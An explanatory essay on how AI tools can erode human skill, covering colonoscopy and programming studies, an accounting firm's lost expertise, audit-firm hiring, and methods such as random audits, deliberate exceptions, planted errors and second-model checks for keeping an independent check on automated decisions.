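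Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres before and after this software came into routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes their results. In the three months before the software arrived, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they performed 648 colonoscopies without the software and found an adenoma in 145 (22.4 per cent).

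That means about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma for every 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 105), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the decline. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, and the patients or the season could have made a difference. The decline remained after statistical adjustment for several of these factors. The review found no other study that had directly tested for lost skill among clinicians.

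A Norwegian trial later tested for the same effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because the national registry records this without waiting for laboratory results.

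| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate. Among the experienced doctors, three found fewer polyps at the end than at the beginning and three found more.

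The trial does not refute the Polish result. By a rough calculation from its confidence interval, the experienced doctors' true final rate could have been from 23 to 31 per cent, so it may have fallen almost as much as the rate in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final phase. As a group, they had also gained well over a year's experience since the first phase, which might have hidden a loss of skill.

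Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without the software, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors who expect the software to point out polyps may search less carefully on the days without it, then recover once they stop using it altogether. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, and some disliked its warning sound, so they may never have relied on it.

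Two other studies are more encouraging but no more conclusive. Okumura and colleagues (2026), as summarised in the Norwegian paper, saw no decline in unassisted detection after the software arrived, but their study covered three years, during which doctors could have improved for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with detection software later scored better on quality measures, but the study included only six doctors.

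### Programmers learning a new library

The strongest of these designs is a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

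The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17 per cent difference, although it is 15.4 per cent of the available points. A difference this large would arise by chance in only about one in 100 such experiments. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. However, everyone in that group finished both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

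The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
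|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These scores average about 51 per cent, which puts the group without AI at roughly 66 per cent. People who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts might have done well on the quiz anyway.

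The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had learned in about half an hour, not what they would remember a month later. Most participants were experienced programmers learning one new tool, and the result may not apply to beginners learning to program. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questioned whether the paper proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers assumed. The paper doesn't show that AI made participants slower, and the table suggests that the harm to learning depends on how people use it.

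The only replication described in the paper is a 20-person pilot by the same researchers, in which the AI group again scored lower. Two earlier pilots had failed because a quarter to a third of the control group used AI despite being told not to. For the main study, the researchers used another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so they had no obvious commercial reason to look for harm. They expect the loss to be larger with newer tools that write code without carefully worded questions.

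### Why the results differ

The tests disagree partly because they used different baselines. Suppose an agent solves 10 problems a day, rises to 14 with AI, and still solves 12 when the AI fails. She has improved, but if she would have reached 13 through ordinary practice, she is less skilled than she would have been without AI. The programmers all started with no knowledge of Trio, and those with AI learned some of it, but less than the others. The Norwegian trial had no group of trainees who never used the software, so it can't show whether the trainees would have improved more without it.

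AI can also raise performance without teaching anything or doing any damage. Shen and Tamkin cite Wiles and colleagues, who called AI an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training. It let them do data-science work, but they lost the ability once it was gone.

The tools also gave people different things to learn from. A suggested reply is a worked example that a support agent can remember and use again, even if the assistant doesn't explain why it works. A box on a screen shows a doctor where to look, but not how to search the rest of the bowel. Among the programmers, explanations were associated with higher scores, but having the AI fix one error after another was not.

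Whether people still do the difficult part themselves probably matters more. Support agents had to run the conversation and decide what to send. Doctors using detection software still controlled the camera, but Troya and colleagues found that their eyes moved less across the screen, so the software may have taken over some of the searching. Programmers who had AI write all their code did almost none of the work that the quiz tested.

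Randomised trials in education support this explanation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about 1,000 high-school pupils, in which an AI tutor without special safeguards raised scores on maths practice by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17 per cent. In another, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and their skill improved by almost one standard deviation, a large effect. The review adds that such trials assigned people to different tools, not different ways of thinking. How much of the thinking people did themselves is therefore still partly a guess.

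Feedback also differs. A support agent who tries an unfamiliar phrase sees the customer's response within minutes, and a programmer gets an error message within seconds. A doctor who overlooks a polyp usually gets no feedback. The patient may develop cancer years later, or another doctor may find the polyp, but the first doctor is unlikely to learn from either event what they missed.

None of these studies varied the explanation, the person's own effort and the feedback separately, so we don't know their relative importance. A support company could test the effect of effort by having randomly chosen agents draft a reply before they see the AI's suggestion. Drafting would take time, but it would keep the agents in practice, and the next model could train on answers that the current one had not influenced. The tests so far are also short. The accountants who lost their software faced a harder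 test because they had to go back to doing the work themselves.

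## Accounting: a skill lost at one firm, and fewer junior auditors

The support assistant was back within a few hours of crashing, but in 2015 an accounting firm in Northern Europe decided to permanently remove a program its accountants had relied on for seven years. The firm discovered only after that decision that its accountants could no longer do the work without the program. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the case, calling the firm AccComp and using invented names for its software and staff. AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units keeps the books of other companies, including energy producers.

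### The work that the software took over

A company's fixed assets are things it keeps for years, such as buildings, machines and cars. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its life, which they call depreciation. In AccComp's country, the accounts and the tax return can use different depreciation amounts, and somebody has to track the difference.

Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. In its accounts, it spreads the cost evenly over ten years, at €10,000 a year, but on its tax return it deducts 25 per cent of the remaining value each year. The tax deductions for the first three years are €25,000, €18,750 and about €14,060, which is about €27,800 more in total than in the accounts. If nobody records that difference, the balance sheet and the tax report stop matching, and after a few years and a few hundred assets the cause is hard to find.

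AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm installed a program that the paper calls FAMSyst. An accountant entered the price of an asset and a depreciation method. The program calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences and produced a report that looked just like the tax agency's form. It also supplied answers to questions that the agency might ask. The accountants said that it worked faultlessly and that the agency, which used to query their reports often, hardly contacted them any more.

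### What happened when the firm removed it

In 2015 AccComp's senior managers wanted to bring everything into one central accounting system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, and the managers did not realise how much the accountants depended on the old one. The accountants had to go back to Excel.

Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency started asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, because FAMSyst had always done it. One accountant, whom the paper calls Amy, said she and her colleagues "kind of didn't even know" they had to do this.

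AccComp called in consultants from the company that had sold it FAMSyst. They traced the missing differences with an Excel model and produced correct tax reports. Another accountant said AccComp would otherwise have faced sanctions, and recalled a client asking how it could trust the firm's figures.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reconstructed this from 25 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and September 2020. Thirteen of the 16 worked at AccComp, two at the software company and one at the national association of accounting firms. The researchers had set out to study automation in accounting generally and learned of the lost skill by chance. In the follow-up interviews they did not mention "skill erosion" unless the interviewee brought it up, which made them less likely to suggest the idea.

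### Three kinds of attention

The researchers conclude that the accountants stopped paying attention to the steps of the work, their own knowledge of the rules, and the finished reports. FAMSyst offered help with all three.

| Attention to | What FAMSyst did | Help it offered | What the accountants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Calculated and allocated depreciation | Explanations of how it had reached a figure | Rarely looked at them |
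| Competence | Kept up with changes in tax law | Notices of changes, a manual and training by the vendor | Mostly left the training to one colleague |
| Outputs | Produced a finished tax report | Statements to support the figures | Submitted the reports unchecked and copied the statements into replies to the agency |

The colleague who went to the training was the "key user", the one accountant AccComp had appointed to attend the vendor's courses and teach the others. This was a weak safeguard, because the firm only encouraged the other accountants to attend outside training and never assessed their skills. Amy recalled not paying attention during the internal sessions because the software already handled the rules. The key user was unhappy about the decision to remove FAMSyst and left soon afterwards, taking most of the firm's remaining expertise.

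The explanations didn't protect the firm either, because nobody had to read them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that they may even have increased reliance, by reassuring the accountants that they could look up the reasoning if they needed it. This matters because software companies often offer explanations as a remedy for blind trust.

This state of mind is called *automation complacency*, the assumption that all is well without knowing whether it is. It can be reasonable. Suppose the software makes one error in 2,000 reports, and a proper check takes half an hour. Checking every report would then take 1,000 hours for each error found, and few managers would pay for that. But the checks would also keep the accountants in practice, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

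### The causal diagram

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues summarise the case in a diagram in which each arrow shows one thing increasing or decreasing another. They start from a standard pattern called "shifting the burden", in which an easy fix for a symptom weakens people's ability to deal with the underlying problem. Their example is drinking coffee instead of getting enough sleep.

Accountants at AccComp had a burdensome task. They could make it easier by paying close attention and becoming more skilled, but that takes years, and software made it easier immediately. The relief made them complacent, so they paid less attention to the work and lost skill. The task then became more burdensome for them, which gave them more reason to rely on the software.

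A second circle involves the managers. Relying on the software saves time, which improves the firm's results. Good results make the managers complacent too, so they stop enforcing training, and the accountants pay even less attention. John, the team leader, said that everything was fine while FAMSyst was running, so the firm had not recognised the danger.

The diagram's least convincing arrow runs from a heavier task to more reliance. The diagram treats the burden as a single quantity, but the work felt light while FAMSyst did it, even as it became harder for the accountants to do by hand. A difficulty they didn't notice could hardly have made them rely on the software more. The best evidence for this arrow comes from after FAMSyst was removed, when the struggling accountants pleaded with their managers to add the automatic functions to the new system. The managers refused at first because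 they thought the accountants themselves should have the knowledge. Their refusal kept the heavier task from leading to more reliance, as it might otherwise have done.

The diagram also has arrows for outside influences. Complicated tax law and clients with many assets make the task more demanding, while reliable software encourages accountants to depend on it. Professional standards can lead managers to keep up training, as they might in a hospital, although the researchers did not see this happen at AccComp. The arrows have no numbers, so the diagram can't show how long a skill will last or how much training would preserve it.

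Four practitioners at two other accounting firms discussed the diagram with the researchers and recognised the problem it describes. They had received a written explanation beforehand, so their agreement is better evidence that accountants find the diagram plausible than that it is correct.

### How far the case goes

The case concerns one firm, and only four of the people interviewed had lost skill themselves. They described seven years of changes from memory, and nobody had tested them before, during or after that time. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that future studies survey the same workers repeatedly. Amy joined at about the time FAMSyst arrived, so some of the skill she lacked was skill she had never learned. The key user, the firm's one remaining expert, left soon after the decision, so the case can't show whether the firm would have avoided the errors if that person had stayed.

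Still, people rarely volunteer that they have forgotten part of their job, and the four accounts agreed with each other and with what colleagues said. The mismatched balance sheets are also independent evidence that something had gone wrong. This makes the case better evidence of lost skill than a fall in headcount would be, but weaker evidence than the detection rates in the colonoscopy studies.

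The FAMSyst case shows the skill loop with almost no data loop. The software followed rules and did not learn from the accountants' decisions. When customers had cases it could not handle, the vendor's developers extended it, so some knowledge passed from customers to the software without retraining. Skill can evidently disappear even when the software is right and is not trained on anyone's decisions.

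If AccComp had kept FAMSyst, its reports would presumably have stayed correct. Its accountants would still have been legally responsible for figures they could not check, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that a firm in this position loses bargaining power with its software supplier. Whether this is worse than paying people to practise a task that software does well depends on how likely the firm is to lose the software. AccComp made that decision itself, without knowing what it was giving up.

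### How the accountants recovered

The accountants could still open old client records in FAMSyst, so they began by extracting spreadsheets from it to work out how it had calculated its figures. This was enough for the simpler cases. For the others, they studied the manual and the tax rules and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law.

The firm organised workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time attendance was compulsory. It also had them write their own manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm decided to remove the software, their skills were clearly improving. One accountant, Mary, said she no longer had to keep checking the instructions.

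AccComp later tried to have the new system handle some of the repetitive steps, but it stopped relying on one person for expertise. The head of the unit wanted team members to solve problems among themselves and turn to the team leader only as a last resort.

The firm had advantages that others may lack. The rules were written down, the old records survived, the vendor still had experts, and the head of the unit knew the subject well. A lender whose underwriters had lost their skill would find it much harder to work backwards from a model with 2,500 variables, because nobody wrote down the model's rules.

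### AI and jobs in audit firms

AccComp's experts lost their skill while still in their jobs. A profession can also lose expertise by training fewer beginners, which is the missing junior loop. Audit firms are a good place to look for this loop because juniors traditionally do much of the routine checking of clients' accounts.

Two studies of audit firms that hired AI specialists reached opposite results on jobs. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used more than 310,000 CVs to find out what share of employees at the largest American audit firms were AI specialists. They then compared firms where that share had grown by different amounts over three years. Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, used a similar method but compared individual offices before and after each hired its first AI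 specialist.

| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 36 firms, 2010–2019 | 648 offices of 163 firms, 2011–2019 |
| Auditor jobs | 3.6% lower after three years and 7.1% lower after four | 4.3% higher |
| Junior jobs | 5.7% lower after three years and 11.8% lower after four | Higher, along with mid-level jobs |
| Audit fees | 0.9% lower after one year and 2.1% lower after three | No evidence of savings for clients |
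| Audit quality | Better | Better |

The figures from Fedyk and colleagues are for a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of AI specialists, which is fairly large for these firms. The researchers found no significant effect on managers or partners. The numbers are consistent if juniors make up about 60 per cent of the accounting staff, because an 11.8 per cent cut in juniors alone would then reduce the total by about 7.1 per cent.

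Law and Shen object that the earlier result concerns growth rather than the number of jobs. Suppose a firm of 1,000 auditors would have grown by 10 per cent without AI, and AI lowers that growth by 7.1 percentage points. The firm would still grow to 1,029 auditors. They also repeated the earlier analysis and found that the result might not hold unless the analysis controlled for both a firm's size and whether it was in the "Big Four". These two variables are closely correlated, which can make an estimate look more certain than it is.

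Their method has weaknesses too. Both teams learned from interviews that audit firms develop AI centrally, so an office without an AI specialist may be using the same tools as an office with one. Offices that hire specialists may also have been growing anyway. Law and Shen tried to correct for that growth by using the local supply of AI talent, which should affect whether an office hires specialists but not how many auditors it needs. This helps, but cities with plenty of AI talent may well also have growing companies that need audits.

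Both results could also be true if offices with specialists gain work from other offices while the firm as a whole hires more slowly. A Big Four employee, whom Law and Shen quote from an earlier study, expected that firms would not dismiss people but "just would not hire as fast". But none of the 11 audit partners Law and Shen interviewed thought AI had replaced auditors or would do so, and several said their headcount had risen. The evidence up to 2019 doesn't establish whether AI reduced the number of junior auditors, and it predates the tools that can read a contract or draft a memo.

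Headcount also doesn't show what the juniors do. Law and Shen mention a study by Christ and colleagues (2021) in which drones and counting software cut the time for a stock count from 681 hours to 19. An office could employ just as many juniors afterwards, but they would get much less practice at counting stock. That may not matter, since the later hours of such a long count probably teach very little. Offices with AI specialists asked more often for cognitive skills and customer service in their job advertisements, so their juniors may have been learning other skills instead.

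### Whether the audits got better

Fedyk and colleagues measured audit quality by restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The same increase in AI specialists was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the chance of a restatement, and 1.4 points in the chance of a serious one. The effect came from the auditors' AI specialists, not their clients', and hiring people with general data-analysis skills had no such effect. This makes it less likely that AI specialists are merely a sign of a technically sophisticated firm.

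But a restatement, like a revert in software, happens only if somebody finds the error. The fall could mean fewer errors or more unnoticed ones, and an error from 2017 had only two years to be found before the study's data ended.

Law and Shen used a measure that depends less on the auditor. Auditors have to warn investors when a company may not survive, and later events show whether it did. These warnings were more accurate at offices with AI specialists. The outcome isn't wholly independent of the auditor, because a warning can frighten lenders and hasten a collapse, but a bankruptcy is much harder to overlook than an accounting error.

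The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, examined how the six largest firms approve automated tools, some of which use AI. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that all six tested whether a tool worked before using it in audits. After that, they mainly counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes, and none formally measured the effect on audit quality. One firm set targets for how much its auditors used certain tools.

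This doesn't show that the tools did harm. The firms supplied most of their information in the second quarter of 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids rather than for gathering audit evidence. They were also planning to improve their monitoring. But usage figures alone, which would have been very high at AccComp, don't show whether staff are using a tool well or have stopped checking it.

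The FRC encouraged firms to develop measures of quality, and at the same time published separate guidance on documenting AI tools. In March 2026 it added guidance on generative AI and on agents, which carry out several steps on their own. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) says that the new guidance was not a response to any deficiencies the FRC had found. Auditors use their professional judgement to decide how much checking an AI tool needs, and the human auditor remains accountable for the result. This accountability gives auditors a reason to stay competent but can't ensure that they do, since AccComp's accountants were also accountable and still lost a skill.

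### Young workers in other occupations

Beyond accounting, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) estimate in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. The gap is consistent with the missing junior loop, but as the title indicates, it is not a general loss of jobs.

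Remote work is another possible explanation for the gap. Many jobs that AI can help with are also ones that people can do from home, and a firm may be reluctant to hire beginners if nobody is in the office to train them. If this is the main cause, the gap should also appear in jobs that people can do remotely but AI can't do well, and it should narrow where staff have returned to the office. Beginners miss the practice either way, so the cause makes little difference to the supply of experts. But it does affect the remedy, because slowing down automation would not help a trainee whose supervisor works from home.

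Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment, which is compatible with the 19 per cent gap. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 graduates would normally enter the most exposed occupations, and 19 of them no longer can. If all 19 find other work, graduate unemployment doesn't change. If none do, it rises by only 1.9 percentage points. A graduate who wanted to be an auditor but became a sales manager is employed, but will not be checking accounts in ten years' time.

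### From fewer juniors to fewer checkers

A firm can have fewer juniors without running short of experts. Suppose an audit firm hires 100 juniors a year, and 20 of them are still there as managers six years later. If it hires 88 instead, in line with the larger estimate by Fedyk and colleagues, and the same proportion stay, it will have about 18 managers. But many juniors leave by choice, so the firm could make up the difference by persuading two more to stay. It may also need fewer managers if AI reduces the work that requires one. The firm could also keep hiring 100 juniors and still end up with weaker managers, if software did all the work juniors used to learn from.

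To show that the loop is operating, researchers would need to test auditors' skills. They could compare auditors with the same number of years' experience from firms that automated the routine work early and firms that did so late. Each would examine the same accounts, containing planted errors, without AI. If auditors from the early firms found fewer errors, and the difference was largest where juniors had lost the most practice, that would be strong evidence of a loss of skill. The researchers would also have to check that the early firms hadn't recruited weaker graduates.

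They would then need to compare the number of auditors who pass such a test with the amount of work that still needs a competent person. A fall in the number of these auditors is a problem only if that work doesn't fall as fast. If auditors from the early firms did just as well on the test, the loss of routine work would matter less than Catalini, Hui and Wu assume in their model, even if there were fewer of those auditors. Either result would take time, because a junior who joined an audit firm in 2023, as generative AI was starting to spread, will not have six years' experience until 2029.

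## Ways to keep an independent check

Testing whether auditors have lost skill would take years, but a firm can start checking its software's decisions at any time. To do so, it needs evidence from sources other than the software and people who can still judge that evidence. Some controls provide the evidence, others keep people in practice, and a few do both.

### Random audits

In a random audit, a firm picks cases by chance and has someone check them, whatever the software decided. Suppose auditors check 300 of a million decisions and find no errors. If 1 per cent of the decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. The firm can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, which still allows up to about 10,000 errors in the million.

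This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked. To lower it to 0.1 per cent, the firm would need about 3,000 cases without an error. At ten minutes a case, that takes 500 hours, compared with 50 hours for 300 cases. The total number of decisions hardly affects the calculation, so an audit takes a large firm much less time per decision than it takes a small firm.

The wholesaler would probably have found the abolished fuel surcharge this way. If 2 per cent of the invoices included it, a random sample of 300 would contain about six, and the chance of drawing none is about 1 in 430. But the clerk would have to check each invoice against the current contract, because comparing it only with earlier invoices would repeat the model's mistake.

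Random audits depend on auditors' skill at recognising errors, which automation may be eroding. The calculation holds only if auditors recognise every error they see. If they notice half, finding no errors in 300 cases rules out only error rates above about 2 per cent. Checking twice as many cases makes up for occasional lapses, but not for a kind of error that no auditor recognises.

An average can also hide errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose one supplier sends 0.5 per cent of the invoices and every one is wrong. A random sample of 300 invoices would include none from that supplier about 22 per cent of the time. A firm that cares about particular groups has to draw a separate sample from each, which multiplies the cost.

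Many firms check only the cases that their software flags as doubtful, so they can't tell how high the overall error rate is. If the software flags 30,000 of a million cases, auditors can check all of those perfectly and still not know whether the other 970,000 contain no errors or 100,000.

A reviewer who checks only the cases where several models disagree can also miss cases that most people would judge differently from the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models all agreed on 319 pairs, but on about 29 of those, their answer differed from the majority of 100 human annotators.

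### Deliberate exceptions

An auditor can check an approved invoice against the contract, but no document shows whether a blocked card payment would have been fraudulent. To find out, the payment company has to let through some payments it would otherwise block. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained how Stripe, an online payment processor, did this. Stripe's model gives each payment a fraud score.

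In his example, which uses invented numbers, the company blocks payments that score above 50 but lets a random 5 per cent of them through. Each payment let through represents 20 similar ones, so it gets a weight of 20.

| Score | Payments | Outcomes known | Fraud observed | Weight | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

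The model therefore identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89 per cent. Without the weights, it would seem to identify only 4,000 of 14,000, or 29 per cent. The exceptions also show that about 20,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments are legitimate. If the company blocked all 100,000, it would wrongly block those 20,000 and miss 10,000 frauds, an error rate of 3 per cent across a million payments.

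The company uses the same weights to train its next model. It can also test any number of new models or blocking rules on the same records, whereas an ordinary live trial compares only the versions in use. It still has to wait for the outcomes, because cardholders may take weeks to dispute a payment, and Manapat allowed 60 days for this.

In this example, the company lets through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped. Manapat suggested treating these losses as a budget, say $10,000 a month, and spending most of it near a score of 50, where the model's predictions are least certain. The company might let through many payments that score 51, but only one in 10,000 of those that score 100.

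Concentrating on uncertain cases saves money but makes the estimates less stable. A payment that had a one in 10,000 chance of getting through has a weight of 10,000. Stripe calculated its figures over the previous 90 days, so they jumped whenever such a payment entered or left that period. This approach also provides the least evidence about confident mistakes. If a lender's model wrongly gave agency nurses very high risk scores, almost none of them would get an exceptional loan. Giving every case a minimum chance of selection would help, if the firm can afford it.

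The exceptions must also be independent of each other. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so letting through one attempt and blocking the next would not show what happens without the model. Manapat recommended making one random choice for the whole payment session.

People outside the company may bear the experiment's losses. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the seller normally loses the money, so the company running the experiment should arguably reimburse the seller. A borrower who is approved at random and defaults may be left with debt and a damaged credit record, which is a reason to keep such loans small and tell borrowers about the experiment.

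Random exceptions also treat similar people differently, since one applicant gets a loan by luck and 19 others do not. But without exceptions, all 20 would be refused, and the lender might never discover an error about them. Many of a system's refusals can be wrong even when it is accurate overall. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that Stripe wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of legitimate payments. By those figures, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments that Stripe blocks, so at least half of the blocked payments would be legitimate.

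Some mistakes are too dangerous to allow on purpose. An airport can't let a random 5 per cent of suspicious bags onto the plane, but it can test its screeners with simulated threats.

### Planted errors

Airports keep an independent check on baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. The screener then learns whether they found it. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback.

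The share of planted threats each screener detects also gives the airport a measure of their skill. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they can return to screening.

Planted threats may also improve attention. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested a remedy on 102 students, who looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10 per cent of the ordinary images contained a T. The students found more of those Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all contained one and gave feedback on the extra images.

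However, the benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both T and O, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the extra images. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets need to closely resemble real ones. A wholesaler that planted only duplicate bills might therefore make its clerks better at finding duplicates without helping them notice an abolished surcharge. The study tested students searching for letters, so the effect on professional screeners may differ.

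People can also learn to recognise when they are being tested. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from one European airport. They estimated that 34 per cent of the airport's planted threats looked wrong or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those projected onto bags.

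Screeners at that airport detected 88 per cent of the planted threats. Even if they caught every unrealistic one, they still caught about 82 per cent of the rest. The measure is therefore probably still of some use despite the flaw, though it can't show how well screeners would detect a new kind of bomb.

An office could plant errors in invoices with little effort, but it would have to remove each error before anybody paid the invoice or trained a model on it. It should also count false alarms, because a clerk who rejected every invoice would catch all the planted errors.

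### Practice without the system

Planted errors keep people alert while they do a task, but they give no practice to people whose task the software has taken over. Aviation has faced this problem for decades. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, which encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when appropriate.

Flying by hand may not preserve the skills pilots lose most easily. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and scan the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

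The study was small and did not test the same pilots before they started relying on automation. Still, its findings resemble what happened at AccComp, where the accountants could use Excel but didn't know they had to allocate the depreciation differences. Practice should include deciding what needs doing as well as carrying out the steps.

Simulators let pilots practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to create in the air. An accounting firm or a lender can similarly have staff practise on old cases with known outcomes, as long as it hides the software's answers. The main limitation is that old cases don't contain new problems. An invoice clerk who practised only on last year's files would learn to accept fuel surcharges even if they were no longer valid.

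Practice on live cases avoids this but can make the work worse. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps slightly less often after they lost the software. That difference may be due to chance, but a hospital would still want to be careful. Where the work allows, people can record their own decision before seeing the software's, as the support agents could with their replies.

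Combining this with a random audit would save money. If the wholesaler's three remaining clerks each checked 100 randomly drawn invoices a month without seeing the model's score, they would produce a monthly sample of 300 and also see ordinary invoices again. Adding a few planted errors would let the wholesaler measure the clerks' skill as well.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI model costs far less than a clerk. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several AI systems judge 5,003 questions, such as whether a student's chemistry answer met a requirement. Judging them all cost about six cents with a specialised classifier and about $20 with the most expensive of the three language models in the main comparison.

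The benefit depends on how often the two checkers miss the same errors. In the earlier invoice example, shared blind spots meant that errors got through on 6 per cent of invoices instead of 1 per cent. More generally, if both checkers miss a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share they both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two models are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong in about 6 per cent of cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that average correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each model chose the better of two answers in 400 cases and was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The correlation has a 95 per cent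 range of 0.42 to 0.68 and may differ for tasks such as checking invoices.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found the same pattern in a larger study of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model that marked the answers of weaker models tended to overrate them, because it accepted mistakes it shared with them.

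Having many models vote often helps little. Kohli estimates that nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model was right.

| Task | Models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
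| Sentence pairs, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set (Kohli) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because a firm doesn't know in advance which model will be best. But to find out, the firm would need trusted answers, which voting can't supply.

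A firm could also send only the uncertain cases to a second model. This catches errors only if the second model is right where the first is wrong. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, the language models repeated 96 per cent of the classifier's most confident errors. If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated about half. Sending uncertain cases to a second model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model, so it mainly saved money.

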